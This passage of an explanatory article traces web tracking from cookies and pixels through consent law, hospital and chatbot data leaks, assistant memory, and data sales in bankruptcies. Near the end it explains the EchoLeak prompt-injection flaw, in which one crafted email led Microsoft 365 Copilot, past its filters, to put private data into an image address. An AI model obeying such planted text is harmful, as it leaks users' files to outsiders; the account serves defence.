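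More troublingly, outside companies still set lasting cookies after a refusal on more than 40% of the roughly 2,100 sites where the program could say no, about as often as before it had clicked anything. Servers belonging to LinkedIn and Google's DoubleClick were among the most frequent sources. Grib and colleagues do not accuse anyone of breaking the law. Some of these cookies may be harmless, and earlier research blamed a lot of such behaviour on badly configured banner software. Whatever the cause, readers cannot tell from the banner whether it works.

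### Separate jars in Safari and Firefox

Two browser makers eventually followed the 1997 standard on third-party cookies. Apple, which earns most of its money from devices, has blocked them all by default in Safari since March 2020. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, began by blocking cookies from known trackers. In 2021 it introduced a method that allows third-party cookies but makes them much less useful for tracking, and later made this the default.

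The method gives each site the user visits its own cookie jar. When the reader from the earlier example opens the health site, ads.example can still set id=48213, which Firefox stores in that site's jar. On the job site, Firefox looks in a different jar and finds no cookie from ads.example, so the server issues a new number, say 90577. It issues a third number at the newspaper. The advertising company then has records of three visitors with one page each. An embedded video player or customer-service chat can still keep track of the user from one page of a site to the next, whereas blocking its cookies outright tends to break this.

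Engineers call these partitioned cookies. In Chrome, Google's browser, they are optional. A server creates one by adding the word "Partitioned" to its Set-Cookie line. Without that word, the server sets an ordinary third-party cookie that works on every site, much as in 1996. Grib and colleagues compared the two browsers on sites where their program had accepted cookies.

| Browser | Sites with ordinary third-party cookies | Sites with partitioned cookies |
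|---|---|---|
| Chrome (partitioning optional) | about 70% | about 40% |
| Firefox (partitioning enforced) | about 2.5%, apparently counting errors | about 70% |

The 70% appears in both rows. Advertising companies that could not set ordinary cookies in Firefox set partitioned ones instead. In Chrome, where they could choose, most kept using ordinary cookies, which can track people across sites. Google's own DoubleClick did too, using partitioned cookies on about 12% of the sites where it was present and ordinary ones on about 55%.

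Partitioning does not settle Franz's objection. A company can still try to recognise a computer by its network address or its combination of settings, a technique called fingerprinting, or can match people by the email address they log in with. Montulli has used the same argument to defend the cookie. He expects that if the law forbade cookies for advertising, companies would move to methods the user can neither see nor delete. This is a fair warning, but a weak reason to keep allowing cookies, the easiest method of tracking.

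### Google's plan and its reversals

In January 2020 Google announced that it planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. Chrome is the most widely used browser, so this would have ended their use for tracking. Google, which also runs one of the largest advertising businesses, proposed replacing the cookies with the Privacy Sandbox, a set of functions that would let the browser do work that advertising companies had done on their own servers.

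One of these, Topics, had the browser sort the user's recent history into broad interests. An advertiser could ask for a few of them, and the browser sometimes included a random one to obscure the real ones. Another, Protected Audience, let a shop add a browser to a group, such as people who had looked at walking boots. The browser later ran a small auction to pick the advertisement. A third, Attribution Reporting, let advertisers learn whether their advertisements led to sales, through delayed and deliberately imprecise reports. These designs were meant to tell advertisers something about their audience without giving them a list of the pages any one person had read. Several research teams found leaks. For example, with enough observations over time, a company could use Topics to recognise the same person on different sites.

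Competition law also stood in the way of removing third-party cookies. Google would still have data from its search engine, YouTube and users' accounts, while its rivals would lose their main source of data and have to depend on tools that Google designed. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority opened an investigation in January 2021. In February 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google, including one not to remove the cookies until the authority was satisfied that competition would not suffer. Privacy advocates had wanted third-party cookies removed since 1996, but the change now needed the approval of a regulator concerned mainly with competition in the advertising market.

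Google postponed the removal of third-party cookies several times. In July 2024 it dropped the plan and said that it would keep them and offer users a choice. In April 2025 it decided against a separate prompt for that choice, so the existing settings stayed, with third-party cookies on by default. Google's commitments to the UK authority were no longer needed, and the authority released it from them in October 2025. On 17 October Google announced that it was retiring most of the Privacy Sandbox and scheduled those parts for removal from Chrome in July 2026. It kept four parts, including partitioned cookies.

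Grib and colleagues argue that companies had given up on the Sandbox before Google did. About 265 organisations had registered to use its restricted functions, but only 50 of them used any part of it in the first week of the study, and only 41 did by January 2026. Protected Audience fell from about 8% of sites in June 2025 to almost none by early August, more than two months before the announcement. Shared Storage, another part of the Sandbox, was used on around 20% of sites until November, when DoubleClick stopped using it and its use fell to almost nothing.

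The study's dates limit the argument, because it began on 23 June 2025, two months after Google had made clear that the old cookies would stay. By then advertising companies had no reason to rebuild their systems around a replacement, however good. The collapse could have happened because the technology was poor or too complicated, or only because the deadline had gone. A study that started in 2023 might have shown which explanation was right. Firefox is the more useful comparison, because companies had no alternative there and adapted.

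The researchers conclude that only regulation could bring about a large shift. That is plausible for a browser whose owner sells advertising. But Apple and Mozilla, which did not depend on their own advertising networks for most of their income, changed their defaults without being legally required to.

### The EU's reform in late 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several of the EU's digital laws. One article, 88b, could have removed most cookie banners by requiring websites to honour a machine-readable signal from the browser, so that people could set their preference once. Jaye had proposed a similar arrangement in 1997, in which the browser would store the user's preference and refuse cookies accordingly.

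Member state governments in the Council of the EU removed the article on 18 June 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *19 groups ask EU to re-insert the cookie banner fix Google lobbied out*. Dachwitz (2026), in *Deutschland und Google wollen Cookie-Banner retten* ("Germany and Google want to save cookie banners"), reports that they did so after intensive lobbying, and the title strongly suggests that it came from Germany and Google. In September, nineteen digital rights groups asked the EU's institutions to restore the article. They regard it as the only real simplification in the package, according to Euractiv's *Simplification des bannières de cookies*.

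The member states' ambassadors agreed their full position on 21 October without it. Under that position, as described in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026), sites would not need consent for cookies that serve any of six purposes, including counting an audience and measuring advertisements chosen based only on the page they appear on. After a refusal, a site would have to wait at least four months before asking again, down from six in an earlier version. Cookies that follow people across sites would still need consent, and the site itself would still have to ask for it. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) drily summarises the governments as wanting fewer banners, but not too few.

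The exemption for advertisements matched to the page is close to the position Kristol's group defended in 1997, when it insisted that advertising could survive without profiles. The exemption gives sites a small reason to prefer these advertisements, because a site that carried no others might not need a banner. It is unclear whether many sites would give up the income from targeted advertising to avoid one.

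None of this is law yet. The Council can start negotiations only once the European Parliament has its own position, and members of Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Article 88b could still return in the negotiations. Until the two sides agree on a text, European sites will keep asking for consent under the existing directive.

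## Tracking pixels: images meant not to be seen

An advertising company can collect cookies through an invisible image just as well as through a banner advertisement. In the late 1990s site owners began adding one-pixel images to their pages so that an advertising company could log readers even where it showed no advertisement. The industry called these images clear GIFs, after their file format. Richard Smith, a computer security specialist, called them web bugs and explained them in *The Web Bug FAQ* (Smith, 1999). The usual name today is tracking pixels.

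### Two pixels on Quicken's home page

Smith found two of his examples on the home page of Quicken, a personal finance program. One image came from DoubleClick and the other from MatchLogic, another advertising company. With some details left out, the tags looked like this:

```
<img src="http://ad.doubleclick.net/ad/pixel.quicken/NEW"
     width=1 height=1>

<img src="http://media.preferences.com/ping?event=reghome&group=register"
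     width=1 height=1>
```

Quicken put the text after the question mark in the second address so that MatchLogic's server would receive it with the request. The text has no effect on the picture.

Smith listed six things the server learns: the computer's network address, the page's address, the image's address, the time, the type of browser, and the value of any cookie the server set earlier. Any server that supplies a picture receives most of these. The image's address can reveal more because the site can write into it whatever it knows about the reader, such as a search term or a step in a registration form.

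Anyone who could put an image on a page could use the method. Smith set up a Yahoo profile with a picture from another server, which logged everyone who looked at the profile. Most of his examples were companies, though. *Web Bugs* (Smith, 1999), a fuller copy of the FAQ that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) put online, adds FedEx, Metamucil and Oil of Olay to the list. Privacy policies rarely mentioned the practice.

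### An email that identifies its reader

By 1999 most mail programs could display HTML messages, so they fetched images too. A sender who put a pixel in a message could learn whether and when someone opened it. *The Cookie Leak Security Hole in HTML Email messages* (Smith, 1999), published later the same month, describes a more serious use.

Suppose ads.example wants to know who reader 48213 is, the one with the visits to pages about diabetes, night shifts and bankruptcy. It pays a shop to include one extra tag in the shop's next promotional email. The shop knows every customer's email address, and its software writes the right one into each copy:

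```
In the email:   <img src="http://ads.example/sync.gif?email=ann@mail.example"
                     width=1 height=1>

When Ann opens it, her mail program sends:

                GET /sync.gif?email=ann@mail.example HTTP/1.0
                Host: ads.example
                Cookie: id=48213
```

The request contains the address and the cookie. The server looks up 48213, finds the three pages, and adds Ann's email address to the record. She has only opened a message, and neither the health site nor the job site has passed on anything about her.

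Smith presented this as something advertising companies could easily start doing. The pixels in his junk mail returned information to the firms that had sent it, and at least one included his address in plain text. Sending the same information to an advertising company would only have required changing the server's name in the tag. An advertising company would have needed many millions of messages to identify a useful share of its profiles, but the tag was under 100 bytes and could be added to mailings that other companies were already sending.

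He wanted Microsoft and Netscape to stop their software from attaching cookies to requests that came from email. Eighteen years later many mail programs, and almost all browsers displaying webmail, still attached them, according to Englehardt, Han and Narayanan (2018), in *I never signed up for this!*

### Spacers

Deleting every tiny image to block tracking would have broken many web pages. HTML gave designers little control over layout in the 1990s, so they often made a gap between two columns by inserting a transparent GIF and telling the browser to stretch it to the right width.

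Smith's FAQ is slightly inconsistent about whether web bugs can be told apart from these spacers. Smith writes in one answer that it is easy, because web bugs usually come from a different server than the rest of the page, and in a later answer that nobody can remove web bugs from pages, because no method distinguishes the two. Both answers make some sense, since a person reading the source of one page could usually guess correctly, but a filter would have to work on every page, and plenty of harmless images also came from other servers. Even a perfect filter for invisible images would have missed visible ones such as banner advertisements. Smith advised turning off cookies and deleting existing ones by hand, since both major browsers kept sending old cookies after the user had turned cookies off.

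### Counting audiences

Advertisers had reasonable grounds for some of this tracking. An advertiser that pays for a million showings has to trust the site's count unless an outside company also counts them, and Smith listed independent counting among the uses of web bugs. Companies also wanted to know whether people who saw an advertisement went on to buy the product. Email senders could stop writing to people who never opened their messages, which presumably suited those people too.

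The Los Angeles Times' *Web ‘Bug’s’ Impact on Privacy Draws Scrutiny* describes a 1999 example from a website on schizophrenia and other mental illness run by the drug company Janssen. A page about famous people who had been mentally ill contained a pixel that reported to DoubleClick. Janssen said it only wanted to find out which material was most popular, but DoubleClick's server still received the request along with any DoubleClick cookie already in the browser. David Medine of the FTC thought it "virtually impossible for the average consumer to detect" the pixels.

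Counting page loads doesn't require a cookie, and counting separate visitors requires only a cookie that works on that one site. A company needs to recognise people across sites only when it wants to connect an advertisement on one site with a purchase on another. Advertisers value this measurement highly, but it also produces the browsing profile. The case for pixels is therefore strong for simple counts but much weaker for the data that companies like DoubleClick collected.

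### DoubleClick and Abacus Direct

In its 1997 privacy policy, DoubleClick said it did not know the name, email address, phone number or home address of anyone who visited the sites in its network. In June 1999 DoubleClick agreed to buy Abacus Direct, which held such information. More than 1,000 direct marketers, mostly catalogue companies, gave Abacus their customers' purchase histories. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and campaign group in Washington, put the database at over 88 million buyer profiles, built from more than 2 billion purchases, in its *Complaint and Request for Injunction, Request for Investigation and for Other Relief*.

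DoubleClick planned to join the two collections through an alliance of online shops and publishers. When a customer typed a name and address into a member's order form, DoubleClick would use the name to find the person's catalogue purchases and its cookie to find the pages the same browser had loaded. The company said members would tell customers about this and let them decline, and that it would not attach medical, financial or sexual information to a name. It dropped its promise of anonymity from the policy in mid-1999.

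Privacy groups protested from the start. In Internet News' *Privacy Groups Troubled By DoubleClick-Abacus Deal*, Jason Catlett of the privacy company Junkbusters warned of "a surveillance database of Orwellian proportions". The first lawsuit came in January 2000. In February, EPIC complained to the FTC, arguing that most people would never visit DoubleClick's site, where they could opt out. Advertisements on the search engine AltaVista brought in nearly a fifth of DoubleClick's revenue, but AltaVista's privacy policy did not name the company. The Dilbert television show's site still told visitors that DoubleClick had no idea who they were.

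The Center for Democracy and Technology, another Washington group, wrote a form email for people to send to sites that used DoubleClick (Internet News, *Privacy Advocates Target DoubleClick Network Members*). This was probably shrewd, since those sites, unlike most of their readers, were DoubleClick's customers. The FTC and the attorneys general of New York and Michigan opened inquiries.

On 2 March 2000 DoubleClick's chief executive, Kevin O'Connor, backed down in a statement that said "I made a mistake" and promised not to link names to browsing until government and industry had agreed on privacy standards. He said the company had never done so. Thomas (2000) circulated the statement to a mailing list in *DCLK admits $2 billion dollar mistake*.

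The FTC closed its inquiry in January 2001 without finding a violation. Its staff concluded that DoubleClick had apparently not used personal information in ways its privacy policy did not disclose. Because DoubleClick had abandoned the plan, the FTC never had to decide whether a company could collect data under a promise of anonymity, change the promise, and then attach names to the old data.

That March a federal judge in New York dismissed the users' lawsuit in *In re DoubleClick Inc. Privacy Litigation* (Buchwald, 2001). The users had sued under laws against hacking and wiretapping. Judge Buchwald accepted DoubleClick's argument that the websites were parties to the communications and had agreed to let it collect them. She also thought that users could easily protect themselves with an opt-out cookie or a browser setting. EPIC had already pointed out that people have to know about a tracker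 before they can opt out.

DoubleClick still settled the remaining suits in 2002. According to Internet News' *DoubleClick Offers to Settle Privacy Suits* (2002), the terms required DoubleClick to get users' explicit permission before combining their names with browsing records it already held. It also agreed to delete data from its tests of merging online and offline records. Those tests are hard to reconcile with O'Connor's statement, unless they did not attach names to browsing records.

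In August ten states ended a 30-month investigation of DoubleClick. The company paid them $450,000 and agreed to use data only as its policy had allowed when it collected the data, according to The Register's *DoubleClick pays up to end privacy probes* (2002). The states had answered the question the FTC left open, but only for DoubleClick.

DoubleClick later sold Abacus at a loss, and Google bought DoubleClick in a deal announced in 2007. Google kept DoubleClick's browsing records separate from the names in its own accounts until 2016, when it changed its policy to allow the two to be combined. ProPublica's *Google Has Quietly Dropped Ban on Personally Identifiable Web Tracking* reports that Google asked existing users to opt in through a notice titled "Some new features for your Google account" and turned the change on by default for new accounts. Google stressed that the change was optional.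 It drew little public attention, but it made possible much of what the protesters had stopped in 2000, at a company that already had people's names and email.

### Counting the pixels

The largest measurement here comes from *Missed by Filter Lists*, which Fouad, Bielova and colleagues released in 2018 and later updated with a new crawl. In February 2019 they ran automated browsers in France on the 10,000 most popular websites, opening each home page and up to ten pages linked from it. They reached 84,658 pages on 8,744 sites. Two machines visited at the same time. A cookie whose value differed between the machines probably identified the browser, while one with the same value on both did not.

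Nearly 95% of the sites had at least one invisible image, and these made up more than a third of all the images the researchers saved. About 85% of the outside requests for invisible images involved some form of tracking, a broad category that includes ordinary audience statistics. By 2019, scripts (programs that a page gives the browser to run) were a more common tracking method, accounting for 34% of tracking requests against 23% for invisible images. Two popular block lists each missed between a quarter and a third of the trackers, partly because a blocker cannot remove a script that the page needs.

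Englehardt and colleagues studied email tracking with a program that visited 15,700 sites and signed up for any mailing lists it could. It gave each site a different email address, and 902 sites sent 12,618 messages. The researchers opened these in a simulated webmail program that blocked scripts but loaded images. About 85% of the messages fetched something from an outside company, and 29% disclosed the reader's email address to at least one such company. Most of the disclosures were clearly deliberate, because the sender had built the address into the message.

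Often the outside company received a hash, which is a scrambled code calculated from the address. The same address always produces the same code, so two companies that both hold it can still match their records. One pixel in a Washington Examiner newsletter produced this chain of thirteen requests:

| Requests | Server | What the request contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Washington Examiner | The reader's email address in plain text |
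| 2 | LiveIntent, an email advertising company | Three hashes of the address, and the part after the @ |
| 3 to 7 | BidSwitch and another advertising company | Codes that seem to identify business partners |
| 8 | LiveIntent | An identifier, apparently from BidSwitch |
| 9 and 10 | DoubleClick | A code for LiveIntent |
| 11 | LiveIntent | An identifier, apparently from DoubleClick |
| 12 and 13 | BidSwitch and one more company | Further partner codes |

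After this, LiveIntent may be able to exchange information about the reader with the other companies without going through the browser again, though the study doesn't show whether they did. The simulated program was more permissive than some real ones, and the collection leaned towards shops and news sites. A typical inbox might therefore contain less tracking, but Smith's 1999 warning still turned out to be accurate.

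### The Meta Pixel on hospital websites

Despite its name, the Meta Pixel is a script that site owners add to their pages. It lets Meta, the owner of Facebook, tell them how their advertisements perform and show advertisements to people who have visited. A one-pixel image can send only what the site wrote into the image's address, whereas a script can detect which buttons a visitor clicks and what they type. Companies now put similar code on AI chatbot websites.

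*Facebook Is Receiving Sensitive Medical Information from Hospital Websites* (The Markup, 2022) reports tests of the websites of Newsweek's 100 top-ranked American hospitals. On 33 of them, clicking a button to schedule an appointment sent data to Facebook. At a Cleveland hospital, the data included the doctor's name and the search term used in the test, "pregnancy termination". Seven health systems had Facebook's tracking code inside password-protected patient portals. Data from volunteers who had installed a browser add-on showed that, in five of the seven, the code sent details of real patients, such as the names of their medicines and their allergic reactions.

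Houston Methodist Hospital replied that clicking a button does not prove someone booked an appointment, and that people often search on behalf of a friend or parent. That is a fair point about a single click, though it would not apply to a patient's own medication list. The hospital removed the code anyway, as did several others. Meta said its filters remove sensitive health data before the data are stored, but it had told a New York regulator, whose report came out in 2021, that the filters were not yet fully accurate. The Markup could not find out whether Meta kept or used the data, so its evidence covers only what the hospitals' pages sent.

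America's health privacy law, HIPAA, binds hospitals but not Meta. Experts told The Markup that the hospitals had probably broken it, though none would say so for certain. A federal court dismissed an earlier lawsuit in 2017, partly because it concerned pages that anyone could read. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, settled another for $18.4 million in January 2022 without admitting wrongdoing. The Markup later found the code still running on the website of one of the group's hospitals.

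### Flo and the question of whose consent counts

Users of the period-tracking app Flo sued Meta, claiming that Meta's code inside the app had recorded their answers to questions about periods and pregnancy, although Flo had promised not to disclose them. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had broken California's 1960s wiretapping law.

This was close to the claim that had failed against DoubleClick. The main difference is that federal wiretap law generally requires consent from only one party to a communication, so DoubleClick could rely on the websites' consent, while California law requires consent from all parties. According to PPC Land's *Jury finds Meta violated privacy law collecting health data*, the jury found that Meta had not obtained it.

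The law sets a penalty of $5,000 for each violation. Meta has said the total could reach billions of dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s Health Privacy Trial Loss Spotlights Power of Wiretapping* (2025), and was still contesting the amount that September. The verdict is likely to encourage similar cases about websites, but other courts don't have to follow it, and it would be harder to present a page about shoes as a confidential conversation.

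In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, according to Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*. The case concerned false public statements about data privacy, so it does little to settle whether a company that describes its tracking honestly is breaking the law.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national privacy authorities, put pixels in emails under the same consent rule as cookies in its 2023 guidelines, on the grounds that a pixel instructs the reader's device to send information back. *Feedback to the European Data Protection Board's Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope* (2024) quotes the guidelines on this point and notes that fonts, scripts and ordinary pictures can track people in the same way.

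### Mail services that load the images themselves

Mail providers can weaken email pixels by fetching the images themselves. Of the providers that Englehardt and colleagues tested, only Gmail and the Russian provider Yandex did this. Gmail rewrites the image addresses in a message so that the pictures come through Google's servers. The tracking company then sees Google's network address and receives no cookie, which breaks the link between Ann and number 48213. But if the image's address contains her email address, the company still receives it. Gmail also normally fetches the image when the reader opens the message, so the sender can still tell that someone opened it.

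*SoK* (2018), a survey of email security, describes a stronger version, in which the mail server fetches every image as soon as the message arrives. Apple introduced something similar, Mail Privacy Protection, in September 2021. Its Mail app loads images in the background through relay servers, whether or not the user opens the message. Apple asks users whether to turn this on, so its use doesn't depend on people looking for a setting.

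The feature makes measurement much less reliable for senders, because a message to someone who uses it can register as opened even if that person deletes it unread. Senders can no longer compare two subject lines by counting opens among these users, or see from the network address roughly where they are. They also can't tell which of these users never read their messages in order to stop writing to them, which was one of the better reasons for having the pixel. Senders can still count clicks on links, but clicks also have privacy problems. In the 2018 email study, about 11% of the links led to pages that disclosed the reader's email address to an outside company.

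## Tracking on AI chatbots

Companies that run AI chatbots put the same kinds of tracking scripts on their websites as shops and hospitals do. But a chatbot's page contains a conversation, in which people may describe their symptoms, debts or marriage. Many chatbots also require an account for features such as saved chats, so the company often has an email address to go with the conversation.

### One question to twenty chatbots

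In April 2026, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues, in *Tracking Conversations*, tested the websites of 20 popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Microsoft Copilot. They opened a new account on each under a made-up name, typed "pregnancy test near me", and recorded everything the browser sent until the answer was complete. The prompt concerns health and hints at the user's location.

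The researchers searched the recorded traffic for the content of conversations and the identity of users. Content meant the question, words from it, the conversation's title, and its address or identifying code. Identity meant the user's name, email address, account number or cookies. Because websites often compress or scramble data before sending it, the researchers also searched for each item in many coded forms, including hashes.

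Seventeen of the 20 chatbots in the study sent information to at least one third party, meaning a company with a different owner. These third parties include fairly ordinary services such as error reporting. Fifteen chatbots sent the conversation's address or identifying code to outside advertising, analytics or social media companies. Three sent the text of the conversation.

Duck.ai, Gemini and Meta AI were the only three chatbots that contacted no third party. Duck.ai, from the search company DuckDuckGo, does not track its users and removes their IP addresses before passing questions to the companies whose models it uses. The absence of third parties means less for Gemini and Meta AI, because Google and Meta own the advertising businesses that receive data from other companies' sites. For example, Gemini sent its page titles to Google Analytics, but the researchers did not count that as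 third-party sharing because Google owns both.

The information left the page by several routes:

| Route | What it carried | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Page title | The question, or a word from it | Kimi to Google's DoubleClick |
| Page address | A code for the conversation | SeaArt to 12 destinations, including Facebook and TikTok |
| Embedded map | The whole question | Genspark to Google Maps |
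| Customer-support widget | The user's name and email address | Claude and Mistral to Intercom |
| Session replay | The question, parts of the answer, name and email address | ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt to Microsoft Clarity |

The support widget sent the name and email address as soon as the page loaded, even if the user never opened it.

### Titles and addresses

Suppose the reader with cookie 48213 puts the same question to a chatbot at chat.example. The chatbot's software names the conversation after the question and uses the name as the page's title, which helps the reader find the right tab later. An advertising script on the page sends the title and address of every page it runs on, as it would for a news article:

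```
Page title:    Pregnancy test near me
Page address:  chat.example/c/5e91

Browser ---> ads.example/view?title=Pregnancy+test+near+me
                             &page=chat.example/c/5e91
             Cookie: id=48213
```

A tracking script that collects page titles can disclose the subject of a chatbot conversation without anyone at the chatbot company or the tracking company planning it. The script's developers wrote it with pages like a shop's in mind, where a title such as "Men's Running Shoes" reveals little. A chatbot's page title is a short summary of what the user asked.

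The page address can also reveal the subject of a conversation. *Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues, 2026) reports that You.com put the user's question in the address, so any script that read the address also received the question. Most chatbots use a code such as 5e91, which reveals nothing by itself, but on some services anyone who has the link can open the conversation. IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* reports that Grok and Perplexity sent such weakly protected links to outside trackers such as Meta's. Even if the link works only for the account holder, the company receiving it can use the code to tell that two records belong to the same conversation.

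Records of browser traffic show what a tracking company received, but not whether it ever opened such a link or read a title.

### Session replay

Session replay lets a website's staff watch a reconstruction of a visit, much like a video. A script copies the contents of the page, records what changes as the visitor scrolls, clicks and types, and sends this to the replay company. Staff usually use it to find out where people get stuck, such as a button nobody notices or a form many visitors abandon.

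When a replay service copies a chatbot's page, the copy includes the conversation. Jazlan and colleagues could read their own question and parts of the answer in the data that three chatbots sent to Clarity, Microsoft's replay service. On ChatOn, for example, the data included the advice that most pharmacies sell home tests. The data also included the test user's name and email address, because the chatbots displayed them on the page. Bekos and colleagues found that on two other chatbots, ZenoChat and Writesonic, Clarity read the question from the box where the user typed it, before the conversation had a title.

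Copilot also used Clarity, but through Microsoft's own address, and the researchers saw only codes for the messages and their order. They recommend that websites set replay services to mask text or keep them off conversation pages, and that they keep users' words out of page titles. These fixes seem easy, and a chatbot company could make them without giving up its audience statistics.

All 20 privacy policies disclosed that the company may collect user data for purposes such as analytics, advertising or personalisation. Eight named none of the outside companies that the researchers saw receiving data. ChatOn, Genspark and SeaArt named some recipients but left out Clarity, which received the most revealing data.

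### Private chats

Seven of the chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Mistral, Perplexity and Qwen) offered a private or temporary mode, so the researchers repeated the test in it. No outside company received any content or identity information in a private chat, and only three received any requests. The notices users see when they open a private chat mostly concern storage and model training, so the companies barely mention the reduction in tracking.

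The result is encouraging, but the researchers started recording when the private chat began, so the figures leave out anything the site had sent while the user was still in normal mode. None of the three chatbots that passed conversation text to Clarity offered a private mode. Users also have to turn private mode on, and in 1997 DoubleClick's Dwight Merriman expected almost nobody to change a default.

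### What a single question misses

The test used one question, typed once, in Chrome, which does not block trackers as Safari and Firefox do. It covered websites, not phone apps. It could not detect data that a chatbot company passes on from its own servers, because that data does not go through the user's browser. Using Chrome probably made the test show more tracking than a Safari user would experience, while the other limits probably hid some sharing.

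Bekos and colleagues tested 42 chatbots in May 2026, 17 of them for education, health or law. They asked two questions in separate chats and then moved between the chats. Twenty-one chatbots sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent the exact questions. Both counts include iAsk twice because it has two modes. Of the 25 general chatbots, 13 sent titles, and at eight of those the same company received both the conversation's title or text and the user's email address. AI Lawyer, a legal assistant, sent both in a single request to Meta and to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

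The researchers examined nine general chatbots more closely. Six leaked information when the user sent a question, but all nine leaked the conversation's title when the user returned to an earlier conversation, because the tracking scripts treated this as opening a new page. On Writesonic, even deleting a conversation sent its title to Google Analytics.

The two studies differ in some findings. Bekos and colleagues list only titles for ChatOn and Genspark, and nothing for SeaArt, where the April test found conversation text going to Clarity. The companies may have changed their settings in the weeks between the studies. The April team also describes unpacking compressed data before searching it, which may have turned up text that a simpler search would miss.

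Jazlan and colleagues report no replies from the companies, but Bekos and colleagues report several. While the study was still under way, ChatGPT and Grok removed the trackers that had been collecting titles. TheLawGPT, another legal assistant, changed its settings after the researchers notified it. Manus, Kimi, QuillBot and SciSpace said they had forwarded the findings to the right teams, and Genspark and ChatOn acknowledged the message.

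The quick repairs support the researchers' view that much of this sharing was unintended, unlike DoubleClick's plan to attach names to browsing records, which was a deliberate business decision. The lack of intent doesn't help users much, since the receiving company gets the same data either way.

### Assistant memory

Like HTTP, a language model keeps nothing from one request to the next, so the chatbot company's software sends the conversation so far along with each new message. Companies have added assistant memory to carry information from one conversation to another.

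Jazlan and colleagues describe two kinds of memory. Saved memories are what the user has asked the assistant to keep, such as a nut allergy. Reference memories are what the company's software has inferred from past chats, such as that the user works nights. The software adds both to the text the model receives, so someone who asks for a recipe doesn't have to mention the allergy again. This is a reasonable purpose, as keeping track of a shopping basket was on the web.

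| | Cookie | Saved memory | Reference memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it is | The user's browser, often as a number that points to a record on a server | The chatbot company's servers | The chatbot company's servers |
| Who can read it | The server that set it | The chatbot company | The chatbot company |
| Can the user see it? | Yes, though the number means little | Yes, in ordinary words | Not necessarily |
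| Can the user remove it? | Yes, in the browser | Yes, one item at a time | The user can turn the feature off |

Saved memory is better than cookies in one respect, because users can understand an entry like "has a nut allergy" but not one like "id=48213". But users can delete a cookie without the company's cooperation, which cuts them off from the record it pointed to. Saved memory is tied to an account, so clearing the browser doesn't affect it, and users have to rely on the company's controls.

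A chatbot's memory resembles a shop's own cookie more than a third-party one, since a single company sets it and reads it. But that company may still see much of a person's life. The advertising company in the earlier example needed images on three sites to connect a reader with diabetes, night shifts and bankruptcy, while the same reader might well ask one chatbot about all three while logged in. Blocking third-party cookies, or giving each site a separate cookie jar, doesn't stop the chatbot company from keeping that record.

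### Private text in an image's address

An outsider can also trick a chatbot into disclosing private text. Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office workers, answers questions using the user's email and documents. In January 2025 Aim Labs, a security research group, told Microsoft about a flaw in Copilot that the group named EchoLeak.

The flaw is a form of prompt injection. A language model receives the user's request and the documents it needs as one body of text, and it can mistake a sentence in a document for an instruction. An outsider who gets such a sentence into a document the assistant reads can try to make it copy private information into a web address in its answer. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, describes the common version, in which the information is sent to the outsider when the user clicks the link. If the address is for an image, no click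 is needed, because the software that displays the answer fetches the image at once. This works much like the tracking pixel in Ann's promotional email, but the assistant fills in the address, so the outsider can receive information found only in the victim's files.

According to Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak*, one specially written email was enough to start the EchoLeak attack, with no click required. Microsoft already had a filter for injected instructions and another that removed suspicious links, but the attack got past both. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) reports that Microsoft finished fixing the flaw in May 2025 and that Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft said nobody had used the flaw against customers and that customers did not need to do anything.

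Willison counts about a dozen products with similar weaknesses. All of them have access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and some way of sending data out. Removing any one of the three would stop the attack. Restricting images and links, to block the third, is probably easiest, because an office assistant that can't read email or documents isn't much use. Fetching images through a relay, as Gmail does, would not be enough, because the relay would still pass on any data in the image's address.

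### Toysmart and Character.AI

A bankrupt company may try to sell its user data. Toysmart, an online toy shop majority-owned by Disney, failed in 2000. It tried to sell the names, addresses and shopping preferences of 250,000 customers, although it had told them that their information would "never be shared with a third party", according to the Los Angeles Times' *FTC Settlement With … Allows Limited Sale of Customer List* (2000). The FTC sued to stop the sale.

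In July 2000, the FTC announced a settlement that let Toysmart sell its customer list only together with the whole website, and only to a company in a related market (FTC, 2000). The buyer would have to follow Toysmart's privacy policy and get customers' consent before changing it in any important way. *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* supported the terms and argued that a company's failure doesn't cancel its promise to customers. *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* objected that the terms put business concerns ahead of privacy. *FTC vs. Toysmart* (Bronski, Chen and colleagues, 2001) points out that customers would have received no notice and no chance to refuse.

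The bankruptcy court declined the settlement in August 2000, according to a business law textbook from Open Textbooks for Hong Kong. In January 2001 a Disney subsidiary agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have the list destroyed. The FTC approved the agreement, as did 44 state attorneys general who had intervened, according to ClickZ's *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*.

Character.AI, whose users chat with invented characters, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It put its platform up for sale, along with the chats of more than 21 million American accounts. About 2.1 million of those accounts were registered to minors. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the sale also included network addresses, location-related data and the risk scores the company had given to users it flagged. Some of the chats were with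 "therapist" characters, to whom users had described self-harm and suicidal thoughts.

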